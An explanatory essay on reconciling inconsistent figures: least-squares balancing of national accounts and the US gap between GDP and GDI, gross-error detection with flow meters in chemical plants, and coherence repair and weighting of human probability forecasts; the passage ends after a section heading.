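In practice the three totals differ because they come from different sources. *A Balanced System of Industry Accounts for the U.S. and Structural Distribution* (Chen, 2006) describes the sources that the US Bureau of Economic Analysis used for 1997. Most data on manufacturers' output came from a census of businesses, most data on wages from reports for state unemployment insurance, and much of the data on profits from samples of tax returns. Each source has faults. Businesses understate their income on tax returns, for example, and the Bureau's correction relied mainly on a 1986 study of 1976 data. Some royalties entered the accounts twice, which created a large gap between the rental and leasing industry's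 estimated output and its estimated inputs.

### Stone's method

In 1942 the British economists Richard Stone, David Champernowne and James Meade proposed using least squares to remove such gaps. Their calculation is the same as in minimum-trace reconciliation, which forecasters developed much later. Egginton (1990), in *A Monte Carlo study of alternative approaches to balancing the national accounts*, gives the formula in modern notation:

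x* = x − V A′(A V A′)⁻¹ A x

- x is the column of figures as first measured, and x* is the column of balanced figures.
- A contains the accounting rules, one in each row, written so that multiplying A by the true figures gives zero. A x is therefore the list of discrepancies.
- V is the covariance matrix of the measurement errors.

The calculation starts with the discrepancies, A x, and scales them by A V A′, the covariance matrix they should have if V is right. Multiplying by V A′ then distributes the result among the figures, with the largest share going to the least reliable.

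Suppose that statisticians estimate a country's expenditure at 1,000 and its income at 960. The only rule is that expenditure minus income is zero, so A is the row (1, −1) and the discrepancy is 40. If income has three times the error variance of expenditure, V has 1 and 3 on its diagonal and A V A′ is 1 + 3 = 4. Expenditure then falls by 10, a quarter of the discrepancy, and income rises by 30, the other three quarters, so both become 990. If expenditure instead has three times the error variance of income, expenditure falls by 30, income rises by 10 and both become 970.

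Both results are consistent, so the GDP estimate depends only on the choice of weights. If the true figure is 1,000, the first choice cuts the total squared error of the unbalanced accounts from 1,600 to 200, while the second raises it to 1,800. Nobody could tell from the second set of accounts that balancing had made them less accurate.

For decades, balancing large accounts also took too much computing. Chen credits R. P. Byron with making it feasible in 1978 with a more efficient algorithm. By 2006, Chen could balance a system with 10,062 unknown figures and 135 accounting rules in less than a second. The remaining difficulty was knowing how reliable each figure was.

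### Where the weights come from

Until the late 1980s, nearly all the weights came from judgement. When Stone applied the method to British data in 1982, he used ratings from 1968 that sorted figures into three bands, with margins of error below 3%, from 3% to 10%, and above 10%. These bands are very wide for setting weights. The method adjusts figures in proportion to their variance, which is the square of the typical error, so a figure with a 10% margin should move about eleven times as far as one of the same size with a 3% margin, yet both could fall in the middle band.

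In a 1989 study, Britain's Central Statistical Office instead asked the people who compiled each figure for a range that had a 90% chance of containing the true value. Egginton points out that some compilers may be more pessimistic than others and so give wider ranges. Balancing would then adjust their figures more, even if those figures were just as accurate. An economist who wanted to balance the Australian accounts in 1988 used Stone's British ratings.

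These judgements affect the results. Egginton cites two studies from the 1980s that balanced British accounts twice, first using subjective ratings and then using the neutral assumption that each figure's error variance was proportional to its size. The two methods produced substantially different balanced accounts.

Statisticians also have to decide how the errors are related, and they usually assume no correlation because no one publishes estimates of the covariances. Suppose that the error variances in the example are 1 for expenditure and 3 for income, but the errors tend to have the same sign, with a covariance of 1.5. The formula now gives 1,020 instead of 990, which is higher than both original estimates. This happens because the income error is also usually larger, so an income estimate below the expenditure estimate suggests that both are too low.

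In 1989 Martin Weale proposed estimating the weights from the data. His method uses the variances and covariances of the recorded figures over time, although these mix measurement errors with real changes in the economy. Suppose that true GDP has a variance of 100, and that unrelated errors add 1 to the variance of the expenditure series and 3 to that of the income series. The recorded series then have variances of 101 and 103 and a covariance of 100. The formula subtracts the covariance from each variance, which removes the real changes because they appear equally in both series. This leaves the error variances, 1 and 3, so the weights are correct even though no one knows the true figures.

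The method fails if the errors depend on the state of the economy. Suppose the income data record only 90% of each rise or fall in GDP. The income series then has a variance of 84 and a covariance with expenditure of 90, and the formula combines the estimates of 1,000 and 960 into 912, far below both. Weale therefore used regressions to remove this kind of bias before calculating the weights. Egginton and a colleague, G. P. Dunn, found it hard to know which variables to include in the regressions, and instead measured how far each series departed from its own short-term trend.

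### A test with known true figures

To compare these approaches, Egginton needed accounts whose true values were known. For the Bank of England study, Egginton took British data for 1979 to 1988 that already balanced, treated them as true, and added random errors with a standard deviation of 5% of each item's average value. Some simulations also had a bias that changed from quarter to quarter but averaged zero over the period. Each simulation balanced 64 figures 500 times, with new random errors each time.

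The simulated statisticians who relied on judgement knew the true variance of every random error, which real statisticians never know. Those who used regressions knew which variables caused the bias but not how strongly, and those who used trends knew neither.

The table shows how many of 69 figures, including some Egginton derived from the balanced ones, had averages over the 500 runs that a statistical test could not distinguish from their true values. It also shows the average size of the remaining error in the first quarter of 1984, excluding two items whose true values were close to zero.

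| Source of the weights | Figures passing, with bias | Remaining error, with bias | Figures passing, without bias | Remaining error, without bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | 9 | 5.3% | 69 | 0.1% |
| Regressions | 5 | 5.0% | 32 | 3.4% |
| Trends | 8 | 6.0% | 26 | 6.0% |

The perfect score for judgement is less impressive than it looks, because the random errors came in pairs of equal size and opposite sign. Egginton shows that with fixed weights such errors cancel in the average, whatever the weights are. A real country has only one set of accounts for each year, so the likely error in a single balanced figure is what matters.

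Judgement with the true variances still did well on that measure. Balancing this way reduced the random error of 35 of the 43 figures that Egginton compared, and cut that of the income measure of GDP from 5% to about 2.5%. But regressions left 56% of the figures with more random error than the raw data, and trends left 70% with more, even though these accounts also balanced.

Egginton also tested how wrong judgements affect the results. Doubling the assumed error of the income measure of GDP increased the actual error of balanced GDP by only about 1%, so Egginton tentatively concluded that the subjective approach is robust. However, this was a mild test because it changed one main weight in a system with several other ways to estimate GDP. A wrong weight adds much more error when there are only two figures to balance, as in the earlier example.

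Balancing removed essentially none of the bias, whichever method was used. For every extra £1 million of bias in a figure, the average error after balancing was £0.97 million to £1.03 million larger. The accounts had only 13 rules for 64 figures, so many possible errors would not break any rule. Estimating the bias by regression and subtracting it before balancing raised the remaining error from 5.0% to 13.5%. In one quarter, the estimated bias in GDP was −£2,391 million when the true bias was −£760 million.

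Egginton recommended the trend method anyway, because all three methods handled bias about equally badly and it needed the least information. The study also suggests a more modest use for balancing, with the adjustments serving as a guide to where better surveys are needed. Studies by the Central Statistical Office and by Dunn and Egginton both found the largest errors in the financial accounts, which record lending and borrowing, but disagreed about many other areas.

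### Spreading the discrepancy over industries

The Bureau of Economic Analysis measures the US economy by total expenditure, which it calls GDP, and by total income, which it calls gross domestic income (GDI). The accounts list the difference, GDP minus GDI, as the "statistical discrepancy". The Bureau's figures for separate industries used to list this amount as if it were an industry. In 2003 the Bureau decided to distribute it among the actual industries in proportion to their gross operating surplus, roughly their profit before depreciation.

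Chen, an economist at the Bureau, objected that this ignores how reliable each industry's figures are. Suppose the Bureau has to divide a discrepancy of 40 between two industries. The first has a surplus of 300 and the second a surplus of 100, but the second industry's income estimate has four times the error variance. Dividing the discrepancy in proportion to surplus adds 30 to the first industry and 10 to the second, while dividing it in proportion to error variance adds 8 and 32. Chen found little evidence that industries with large surpluses contribute more to the discrepancy. The Bureau's procedure also used subjective standard deviations in a later step and ended with manual changes to some industries, which made it hard to replicate.

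Chen instead applied Stone's method to 65 industries and 69 groups of products, using as much evidence as possible about the quality of each figure. The Census Bureau and the tax authorities supplied estimates of sampling error, the error that comes from surveying only some businesses. But those estimates don't cover double counting or misreporting, and analysts sometimes relied on their own judgement to correct for these faults.

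No survey had settled how reliable the estimates of final spending were. Chen treated them as exact because the Bureau considered them the most accurate, citing research from 2005 that found only small revisions to them. Expenditure therefore has an error variance of zero in the formula, so if expenditure is 1,000 and income is 960, both become 1,000. The method can then reveal errors in the income and output figures of particular industries, but if the error is in the spending data, it will adjust figures for industries that were measured correctly.

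### Two gaps in the US accounts

The Bureau of Economic Analysis still leaves the gap between GDP and gross domestic income open in its main accounts. It considers GDP the more reliable measure, according to the notes to its *Gross Domestic Income*, but publishes both. It also publishes their average, which is what Stone's method gives if the two are equally reliable. Britain's Office for National Statistics balances the three measures in its annual accounts to arrive at a single GDP. A single figure is convenient for anyone who needs numbers that add up, but publishing two lets users apply their own weights and notice when the gap is growing.

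The usual argument for watching the gap comes from the recession that began in December 2007. The Bureau first estimated that GDP had grown at an annual rate of 0.6% in the first quarter of 2008. Jeremy Nalewaik, then an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, argued that the downturn had shown up earlier and more strongly in the income data than in GDP. By 2011 the Bureau had revised its first-quarter figure to a fall of 1.8%, and its figure for the last quarter of 2008 from a fall of 3.8% to one of 8.9%. In this case, the revisions moved the expenditure estimates towards the weaker picture that the income data had given.

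Even then, GDI was an imperfect early warning because the Bureau publishes it later than the first estimate of GDP. The Bureau has since revised both measures, so today's historical series cannot show how clear the signal was at the time.

When GDI again fell behind GDP in 2022 and 2023, people feared that it signaled another downturn. A major revision in September 2023 reduced the gap from 1.9% to 1.6%, according to *America's Economy Was Bigger Than We Thought*, from the economics newsletter Apricitas. The revision raised both measures, so it must have raised GDI by more.

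In May 2024, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Income* series still put income for the whole of 2023 at $26.85 trillion, about $510 billion below the Bureau's GDP estimate of $27.36 trillion. That September, the Bureau raised GDP for 2023 to $27.72 trillion. By June 2025, the gap for that year had narrowed to about $245 billion. The Bureau had raised its estimate of GDP by $360 billion and its estimate of GDI by more than $600 billion, so this time the income estimate moved towards the expenditure estimate.

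In both episodes, a large gap between GDP and GDI correctly signaled a large revision, but not which measure would change more. Trusting GDI because of what happened in 2008 would have been a mistake in 2023. Averaging the two measures would have helped in 2008 but not in 2023, when the average of the original figures, $27.1 trillion, was further from the later estimates than GDP alone.

No other weights would have worked for 2023 either. If the errors are unrelated, Stone's method always gives a figure between the two estimates, here $26.85 trillion and $27.36 trillion, and the later estimates of both GDP and GDI are above that range. Much of the error was common to both measures, so it did not show up in the gap between them. Balancing could have corrected it only if someone had known in advance how the two errors were related.

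The narrowing did not last. The table compares the gap in two closely related Federal Reserve Board series, *Gross Domestic Product (GDP); Statistical Discrepancy (Calculated from Components), Transactions* as of June 2025 and *Gross Domestic Product (GDP); Statistical Discrepancy, Transactions* as of June 2026. A positive number means GDP was higher than GDI.

| Year | Gap as of June 2025 ($ billion) | Gap as of June 2026 ($ billion) |
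|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2 | 38 |
| 2022 | −76 | 0 |
| 2023 | 245 | 326 |
| 2024 | 192 | 296 |
| 2025 | – | 230 |

The gap disappeared for 2022 but grew for 2023 and 2024. April 2026 figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Statistical discrepancy as a percentage of GDP* put it at 1.2% of GDP in 2023, 1.0% in 2024 and 0.7% in 2025.

The annual update of September 2025 came between the two dates in the table. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product, 2nd Quarter 2025 (Third Estimate), GDP by Industry* (2025) reports that inflation-adjusted growth from 2019 to 2024 still averaged 2.4% a year for GDP and 2.3% for GDI. These rates are rounded too coarsely to show whether GDP or GDI caused the wider gap. A change of 0.1 percentage points a year adds up to about 0.5% of GDP over five years, which is more than the gap changed in any year in the table.

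The same update appeared to settle a disagreement about the second quarter of 2025. Earlier estimates of annualized growth were 3.3% for GDP and 4.8% for GDI. The Bureau of Economic Analysis raised the GDP figure and lowered the GDI figure, bringing both to 3.8%. Three months later, it cut its estimate of GDI growth for that quarter to 2.6%. The exact match was a coincidence, and anyone who took it as confirmation of the 3.8% figure would have been relying on an income estimate that was about to change.

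The latest annual update, released on September 30, 2026, revised figures from the start of 2021 onward. With that update, estimated growth in the second quarter of 2026 rose from 1.5% to 2.2% for GDP and from 2.2% to 2.6% for GDI, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). This time the expenditure-side estimate, GDP, rose more.

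In November the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) revised second-quarter GDI growth down to 2.3%, and put third-quarter growth at 4.3% for GDP and 4.4% for GDI. The two measures now show nearly the same growth rate, but they may still give different figures for the size of the economy, since two totals that grow at the same rate stay the same percentage apart.

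## One faulty meter in a chemical plant

An engineer who suspects a flow meter can take it off the pipe and test it, whereas economists can't inspect a country's true income. Chemical engineers therefore use inconsistent readings to find faulty instruments as well as to improve their figures. They adjust the readings to satisfy the conservation of mass, a method called data reconciliation. When a plant runs steadily, the mass flowing into a vessel or junction must equal the mass flowing out.

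Tamhane and Mah (1985), in *Data Reconciliation and Gross Error Detection in Chemical Process Networks*, explain why readings break this rule. Every meter has some random noise. A badly calibrated or broken meter, or an unnoticed leak, can also cause a gross error.

The least-squares formula that statisticians use to balance national accounts works well against random noise, but gross errors are harder to deal with. *Deconstructing Principal Component Analysis Using a Data Reconciliation Perspective* (2015) reports a simulation of a process with six flows and four balance equations. Reconciliation reduced the typical error in each of the six flows over 1,000 sets of noisy readings.

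### How one bad reading spreads

Suppose 100 tonnes of water an hour flow through a pipe with four meters in a row. The third meter reads 130 and the others read 100. No water enters or leaves between them, so all four should agree. Least squares with equal weights replaces every reading with the average, 107.5.

The summed squared error falls from 30² = 900 to 4 × 7.5² = 225, as the projection guarantee requires. But the adjustment also makes three correct readings wrong, an effect engineers call smearing, even though all four figures now agree perfectly.

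*Theory and practice of simultaneous data reconciliation and gross error detection* (Özyurt and Pike, 2004) relates smearing to a method's breakdown point, the smallest share of bad data that can push its result arbitrarily far from the truth. For least squares this share is close to zero. If the third meter read 1,030, the reconciled flow would be 332.5, but the median of the four readings would still be 100. Smearing can also affect how a plant runs, because some plants use reconciled figures to choose their operating settings. Engineers therefore test for gross errors before they trust the adjusted values.

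### Finding the faulty meter

The adjustments are +7.5, +7.5, −22.5 and +7.5, so the third meter stands out. The standard tests compare such adjustments with what noise alone would produce. Suppose each meter's noise has a standard deviation of 5 and is unrelated to the noise of the others.

The global test checks whether the readings as a whole are too inconsistent to be explained by noise alone. It combines the discrepancies, here the differences between neighbouring meters, into one number that allows for their expected size. When the meters' errors are unrelated, you can get the same number more easily by dividing each adjustment by the meter's standard deviation, squaring the results and adding them up. This gives (3 × 7.5² + 22.5²) / 5² = 27. If there were only noise, the number would follow a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, one for each independent equation,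 and would exceed 7.8 only 5% of the time. There is almost certainly a gross error, but the test doesn't locate it.

The measurement test, which Mah and Tamhane proposed in 1982, checks each meter separately by dividing its adjustment by the standard deviation the adjustment would have from noise alone. Here that standard deviation is 5 × √¾ = 4.33, slightly less than 5 because each reading is part of the average that replaces it. The result is 5.2 for the third meter and 1.7 for the others. Testing four meters gives four chances of a false alarm, so the threshold is 2.49 instead of the usual 1.96, and only the third meter exceeds it.

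Serial elimination removes one meter at a time and repeats the global test on the rest. With three meters left, the threshold is 6.0.

| Meter | Reading | Adjustment | Measurement test | Global test without this meter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | +7.5 | 1.7 | 24 |
| Second | 100 | +7.5 | 1.7 | 24 |
| Third | 130 | −22.5 | 5.2 | 0 |
| Fourth | 100 | +7.5 | 1.7 | 24 |

The alarm ends only when engineers remove the third meter, which also restores the correct flow of 100. If several meters may be faulty, engineers can remove the one with the highest measurement test result, reconcile the remaining readings and repeat until no result exceeds the threshold.

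A larger fault is easier to detect, but smearing can then make correct meters fail the test too. If the third meter read 150, its test result would be 8.7 and the others' results would be 2.9, also above the threshold.

*Flow Fusion* (Sjulstad, Monteiro and Grimstad, 2024) describes a case of this at an offshore oil field in Norway. A physical meter, a physics-based simulation and a machine-learning model each give a flow figure for every well. In November 2022 the reconciled flow for one well lay between the three figures, and all three failed the test. On one day the test results were 8.7 for the simulation, 4.1 for the meter and 5.1 for the machine-learning model.

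The simulation was at fault because it did not cover the well's operating conditions. When one of three equally reliable figures is wrong, its test result should be about twice as high as the others, which is close to what happened. But the engineers found the cause only in hindsight, and the software kept all three figures in the calculation.

### When the tests can't locate the fault

If the pipe had only two meters, reading 100 and 130, reconciliation would move both to 115. The adjustments, +15 and −15, are the same size, so both meters have the same test result, 4.2. Something is clearly wrong, but removing either meter ends the alarm, and there is no way to tell from the readings which one to trust.

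A third meter helps only if it doesn't share the fault. Suppose three meters read 100, 130 and 130 and the true flow is still 100. The average is 120, so the only correct meter gets the largest adjustment. Removing it leaves two meters that agree on the wrong value. If all four meters in the original example share the same error and read 130, no reading needs adjusting and no test raises an alarm.

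Adding equations can help in the same way as adding meters. Tamhane and Mah give the example of a process unit with two inflows and two outflows. If the only equation is that total inflow equals total outflow, all four meters have a test result of 0.625. That is far too low to trigger an alarm, and the four results would equal each other however large the fault was.

But the streams contain three chemicals in known proportions, so each chemical must balance separately. With these three equations, the global test gives 8.5, above its threshold of 7.8, and the measurement test flags one inflow and one outflow. Removing either measurement ends the alarm, so the tests don't show whether one meter is faulty or both. Another common method, testing each equation separately, finds nothing because the two suspected errors roughly cancel out.

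Tamhane and Mah's other example, a plant that makes ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen, shows how knowledge of the process can locate a fault. Two hydrogen readings, one for the fresh gas entering the plant and one for the unreacted gas leaving the separator, had the same test result of 3.9. Removing either reduced the global test result from 15.8 to 0.3. But without the separator reading, the balance equations implied impossible negative flows of hydrogen in five pipes. Without the fresh gas reading, all the reconciled flows looked reasonable, and the hydrogen entering the plant came to 98 moles per second instead of the recorded 89.

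The ammonia plant also shows how easily a fault can escape detection. After the separator, a junction sends some of the unreacted gas back to the reactor and releases the rest. Both streams must contain the gases in the same proportions. When Tamhane and Mah left out the equations that require this, the global test result fell to 0.08 and the reading of 89 passed unchanged.

*Data evaluation for wastewater treatment plants* (Le, Carrera and colleagues, 2025) also made better use of existing meters, at a plant in The Hague. It compared two ways of writing the balance equations. The first treats the daily mass of phosphorus in a stream, for example, as a single figure. The second keeps water flow and phosphorus concentration separate, so the same flow reading has to fit the balances for water, phosphorus, nitrogen and organic matter. The second produced fewer false alarms about correct readings.

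An alarm can also mean that an equation is wrong. Suppose all four meters on the pipe are accurate, but a leak between the second and the third loses 10 tonnes an hour. The readings are 100, 100, 90 and 90, and reconciliation changes them all to 95. This makes four correct readings wrong and hides the leak. The global test statistic is only 4, well below its threshold, so there is no alarm.

### How often the tests find the fault

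Özyurt and Pike simulated several industrial systems, added gross errors to some of the readings and counted how many of these errors the tests found. The table compares two of their methods on three systems. "One pass" means reconciling by least squares and testing all the adjustments at once. "Repeated" means removing suspect readings step by step. The number of independent checks is the number of equations left after solving for the unmeasured quantities.

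| System | Readings | Independent checks | Method | Faults found | False alarms per trial | Reduction in total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfuric acid plant | 43 | 29 | One pass | 88% | 6.7 | 64% |
| | | | Repeated | 84% | 3.1 | 72% |
| Steam network | 28 | 12 | One pass | 76% | 7.6 | 41% |
| | | | Repeated | 68% | 1.4 | 56% |
| Heat exchangers | 16 | 3 | One pass | 47% | 2.1 | 4% |
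| | | | Repeated | 25% | 0.9 | 3% |

In the steam network, about seven of the 28 readings were faulty in each trial, with errors of 10% to 100% of the true flow. The one-pass method flagged about five of them, but it also flagged nearly eight correct readings, so a flagged reading was more likely to be correct than faulty. The repeated method found slightly fewer faults with far fewer false alarms. This gives an engineer a much better list of meters to inspect, although the method still missed almost a third of the faults.

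These counts may slightly overstate the false alarms. Half of the ordinary noise came from a Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces very large errors, so some readings that counted as correct were far off.

The tests did best in the system with the most checks per reading and worst in the one with the fewest. This would be expected if redundancy makes faults traceable, but the sizes of the faults also differed between the systems. The choice of method also mattered. For the heat exchangers, a method that gives less weight to large errors found 60% of the faults and reduced the total error by 31%. On the steam network, another such method did about as well as the repeated tests, reducing the error by 53%, and needed one calculation instead of an average of seven.

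Real faults may be subtler than simulated ones, which are often large. *Data Reconciliation for Industrial Experiments* (Mazurié, Jardin and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which the French electricity company EDF deliberately built defects into a water test loop, upstream of a flow meter. The defects were two shapes of weld bead and a sudden change in the pipe's diameter. The engineers collected 105 sets of measurements for each defect, some with the defect in place and some without. Reconciliation was effective only for the most pronounced defects. In a separate facility for testing ventilation equipment, however, it revealed two invalid experiments that nobody had noticed.

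Detecting a fault also tends to be easier than finding its cause. *OperAItor* (2026) describes a system of AI agents for operating chemical plants, with a monitor that learns how measurements normally relate. In one test, a pressure sensor began to give biased readings, and the monitor confirmed a fault within a minute. But when the system ranked possible causes, it often confused faults with similar early symptoms, such as a biased pressure sensor and a partly blocked vent. About half an hour after the sensor fault began, the plant's controls had responded to the false readings enough to disturb the process itself.

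### Why engineers should keep the original readings

Once someone has replaced the four readings on the pipe with 107.5, nobody can work out which meter was wrong. Readings of 115, 100, 115 and 100 would have produced the same figures. An engineer who has the original readings can repeat the tests later with a new meter, another equation or a better estimate of the noise.

A long record can also reveal faults too small to see in one set of readings, because random errors tend to cancel over time while a badly calibrated meter keeps needing a correction in the same direction. Suppose the third meter reads only 8 tonnes too high. Its typical adjustment is −6, which gives a test result of 1.4, well below the threshold. If the noise is independent from hour to hour, averaging 16 hourly readings reduces it to a quarter, and the test result rises to about 5.5.

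Even readings that fail a test belong in the record, because the test may have flagged the wrong meter. With readings of 100, 130 and 130, the tests would lead an engineer to discard the 100. If a later inspection showed that the other two meters shared a calibration fault, the discarded reading would be the only correct measurement of the flow. The software that Sjulstad and colleagues describe sends its warnings to the oil field's database, where engineers can use them to decide which instruments to service or recalibrate.

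## Human forecasters whose probabilities do not add up

Engineers use inconsistent readings both to correct their figures and to find faulty meters. Researchers who study human judgement do much the same with inconsistent probabilities, adjusting each person's answers to the nearest consistent set. When they combine several people's answers, they may also give less weight to people whose answers needed the most adjustment.

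Most people's probabilities are inconsistent. In *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, Osherson, Lane and colleagues asked college students for the chances of various weather events, and none gave consistent answers. Professionals are inconsistent too. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) gave 50 British intelligence analysts four possibilities, exactly one of which was true. On average, their probabilities for the four added up to about 165%.

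### Combining forecasts from many people

The average of several people's forecasts can be inconsistent even if each person's forecasts are consistent. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, give an example in which three people each answer only two of three questions. The table uses their numbers, with events added for illustration.

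| | The economy grows | Google's shares beat the market | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.75 | 0.20 | – |
| Bob | 0.60 | – | 0.40 |
| Chris | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.675 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Nearest consistent set | 0.675 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The averages make both events together more likely than one of them alone, which is impossible. In 2006 Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi proposed pooling everyone's answers and finding the consistent set of probabilities with the smallest total squared difference from those answers, as in the last row. If everyone is consistent and answers every question, this gives the ordinary average.

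For hundreds of people and thousands of events, the exact calculation takes too long, so Predd and colleagues repair a few related forecasts at a time and go through the whole collection repeatedly. Each step leaves the forecasts at least as close to every consistent set as they were before. The actual outcomes are one such set, so the total squared error never rises above that of the original forecasts, even if the repair is unfinished.

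Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2008) report in *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* that their method made real forecasts more accurate, with gains competitive with those of rival methods. But according to Collins, Mandel and colleagues in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, this study also weighted people's forecasts by their consistency, so its results don't show what repairing the probabilities achieved on its own.

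### What repair did for intelligence analysts

The study of intelligence analysts does separate the two. Mandel and colleagues told the analysts about a man who belonged to one of four tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the local population. The analysts also learned 12 facts about him, such as his age group and the languages he spoke, and how common each trait was in each tribe. If the traits are unrelated within a tribe, the correct probabilities for the four tribes are 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

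The table shows how far each set of answers was from these probabilities on average. The rows for equal probabilities and population shares are calculations from the study's figures, added for comparison.

| Answers | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.33 |
| Random numbers after repair | 0.21 |
| Analysts' original answers | 0.23 |
| Analysts' answers after repair | 0.15 |
| 25% for every tribe | 0.135 |
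| Each tribe's share of the population | 0.095 |
| Average of all 50 analysts after repair | 0.09 |

Repair alone reduced the analysts' error by 35%, and repair followed by averaging reduced it by 61%. But repair also reduced the error of random numbers by 36%. Most of the benefit came from shrinking probabilities whose total was too high, which requires no knowledge of the tribes. Even after repair, the typical analyst did worse than someone who ignored the evidence and answered 25% four times.

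The analysts did have some relevant knowledge, however. Averaging more of their answers brought the ranking of the four tribes by likelihood closer to the correct one, while averaging random answers did not improve it.

Repair may also have hidden a problem with the analysts' training. Half of them had just learned Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a technique that intelligence agencies teach for weighing evidence, and used it on this task. Their probabilities added up to 177%, compared with 154% for the other half, and their average error was 0.26, compared with 0.21. These differences may be due to chance. But after repair the two groups were about equally accurate, so an agency that kept only the repaired figures would have seen no sign that the technique might be reducing accuracy.

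### Giving consistent people more weight

Repair treats everyone's answers alike, whereas weighting tries to pick out the people who know more. A common formula is

weight = e^(−β × distance)

The distance is how far a person's answers had to move to become consistent, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. β sets how heavily the formula penalises inconsistency. When β is zero everyone counts equally, and when it is very high only the most consistent people count.

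Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, tested coherence weighting on 58 psychology students. According to Collins and colleagues, the students judged four related statements on each of 60 topics. For example, they gave the probabilities that the first man on the moon was Neil Armstrong, was not Armstrong, was Buzz Aldrin, and was either Armstrong or Aldrin. The probabilities for Armstrong and for Aldrin should add up to the probability that it was one or the other.

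Suppose one student knows the answer and another is guessing. The table shows how repair and weighting affect their answers when β is 10.

| Answers | Armstrong | Aldrin | One of the two | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Guesser after repair | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Student who knows | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Equal average, after repair | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.095 |
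| Weighted average, after repair | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.009 |

Repairing the guesser's answers barely improves them, because the discrepancy is small and reflects little of the error. But the discrepancy also suggests that the guesser doesn't know the answers. The formula therefore gives the guesser only 18% as much weight as the other student, which removes most of the remaining error from the average.

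Weighting by consistency works only if the consistent person is right. A student who is certain that Aldrin was first will answer 0, 1 and 1, which is just as consistent. Averaging these answers equally with the guesser's repaired answers gives a total squared error of 1.0, and weighting by consistency raises it to 1.7.

### How large the gain is

Karvetski and colleagues' study is a source of the often repeated claim that such methods improve accuracy by up to 30%. That was the largest improvement, not a typical one. The figure also compares a plain average with a method that both repairs and weights the answers, so it doesn't show how much weighting alone adds. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) cites this study and three others for a gain of "more than 30%" and credits all of it to weighting.

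Collins and colleagues later isolated the effect of weighting by repairing all the students' answers first, then comparing the mean absolute error of weighted and plain averages. Any reduction in this error must come from the weights, because plain averaging can't reduce it when a statement is either true or false. For example, if two people give a true statement probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, their errors are 0.4 and 0.2, or 0.3 on average, and their average answer of 0.7 is also off by 0.3.

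Weighting reduced the error by up to 21.4%, but this too was the best result from many combinations of formula, penalty and group size. It came from simulated groups of 100. The researchers drew repeatedly from about 30 students to create these groups, so each one included many of the same people more than once.

Weighting helped more when all the other topics came between related statements. Students who see the statements together can make their answers add up without knowing anything about the moon landing. If they have forgotten their earlier answers, students who know the facts will still be consistent, but those who are guessing usually won't.

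*Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2011) describes the largest test on forecasts of real events. About 16,000 people gave nearly half a million probabilities for events related to the 2008 US presidential election. The researchers combined these forecasts and adjusted them to be consistent. The results were significantly more accurate when they gave more weight to people who seemed more credible, judged partly by how consistent their probabilities were, than when they used no weights.

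For the intelligence analysts, weighting by consistency worked slightly worse than a plain average. Mandel and colleagues suggest this is because every analyst had all the relevant information, so consistency could not indicate who knew more.

That can't be the whole explanation, because weighting achieved its largest gain, up to 38%, in another task that supplied all the information. In experiments that Collins and colleagues reanalysed, 2,858 people received statistics about two species of turtle and had to work out others using Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities given new evidence. Anyone who applied the rule correctly was both consistent and right, so consistency was nearly the same as accuracy. The analysts could be consistent without using the evidence, because their probabilities only had to add up to 100%. Most forecasting questions are more like the analysts' task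 in this respect, so we can infer little about forecasting from the 38% gain.

### When consistent people are wrong

Some people's probabilities are consistent because they give the same answer to every question. Someone who has no idea whether a statement is true may give both it and its opposite a 50% chance, and these add up to 100%. Karvetski and colleagues got better results when they ignored the relation between a statement and its opposite and checked instead whether the probabilities for Armstrong and Aldrin added up to the probability that it was one of the two. Someone who answers 50% every time fails this test, because the two separate probabilities add up to 100% and the combined one is only 50%.

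Even a few such people can make a group's forecasts less accurate if the penalty for inconsistency is severe. In the turtle experiments, four participants answered 50% to every question and counted as consistent. With the heaviest penalty, groups of 100 were less accurate than groups of 25 in one version of the task, because larger groups were more likely to include one of these four and give that person a high weight.

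People can give consistent forecasts and still be biased. *Citizen Forecasts of the 2008 U.S. Presidential Election*, by Miller, Wang and colleagues, surveyed more than 19,000 people and found that partisans overrated their own candidates. The combined forecasts were still highly accurate because the two sides' biases cancelled out. Averaging would not have helped if everyone had favoured the same candidate.

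The strength of the link between consistency and accuracy in people is still uncertain. Most early studies found only a weak link, but Collins and colleagues object that several of these had too few participants and measured inconsistency in a way that let errors in opposite directions cancel out.

Mellers and colleagues studied "superforecasters", the most accurate 2% of participants in forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence. On five problems that required Bayes' theorem, superforecasters gave the right answer more often than other forecasters or students did. For example, 40% of them correctly worked out the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer, compared with 18% of other forecasters and 11% of students. But superforecasters who got a problem wrong were usually about as far off as everyone else. Superforecasters also scored higher on intelligence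 tests and worked harder at forecasting, so their coherent reasoning may not be what made their forecasts accurate. And the problems did not test whether their own forecasts agreed with one another.

People's consistency on a topic seems to reflect their knowledge of that topic more than their general skill at judgment. When Collins and colleagues weighted students' answers on each topic by their consistency on the other 59, accuracy improved only slightly. The improvement almost disappeared when the students had judged related statements together.

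### When forecasts contradict their own reasons

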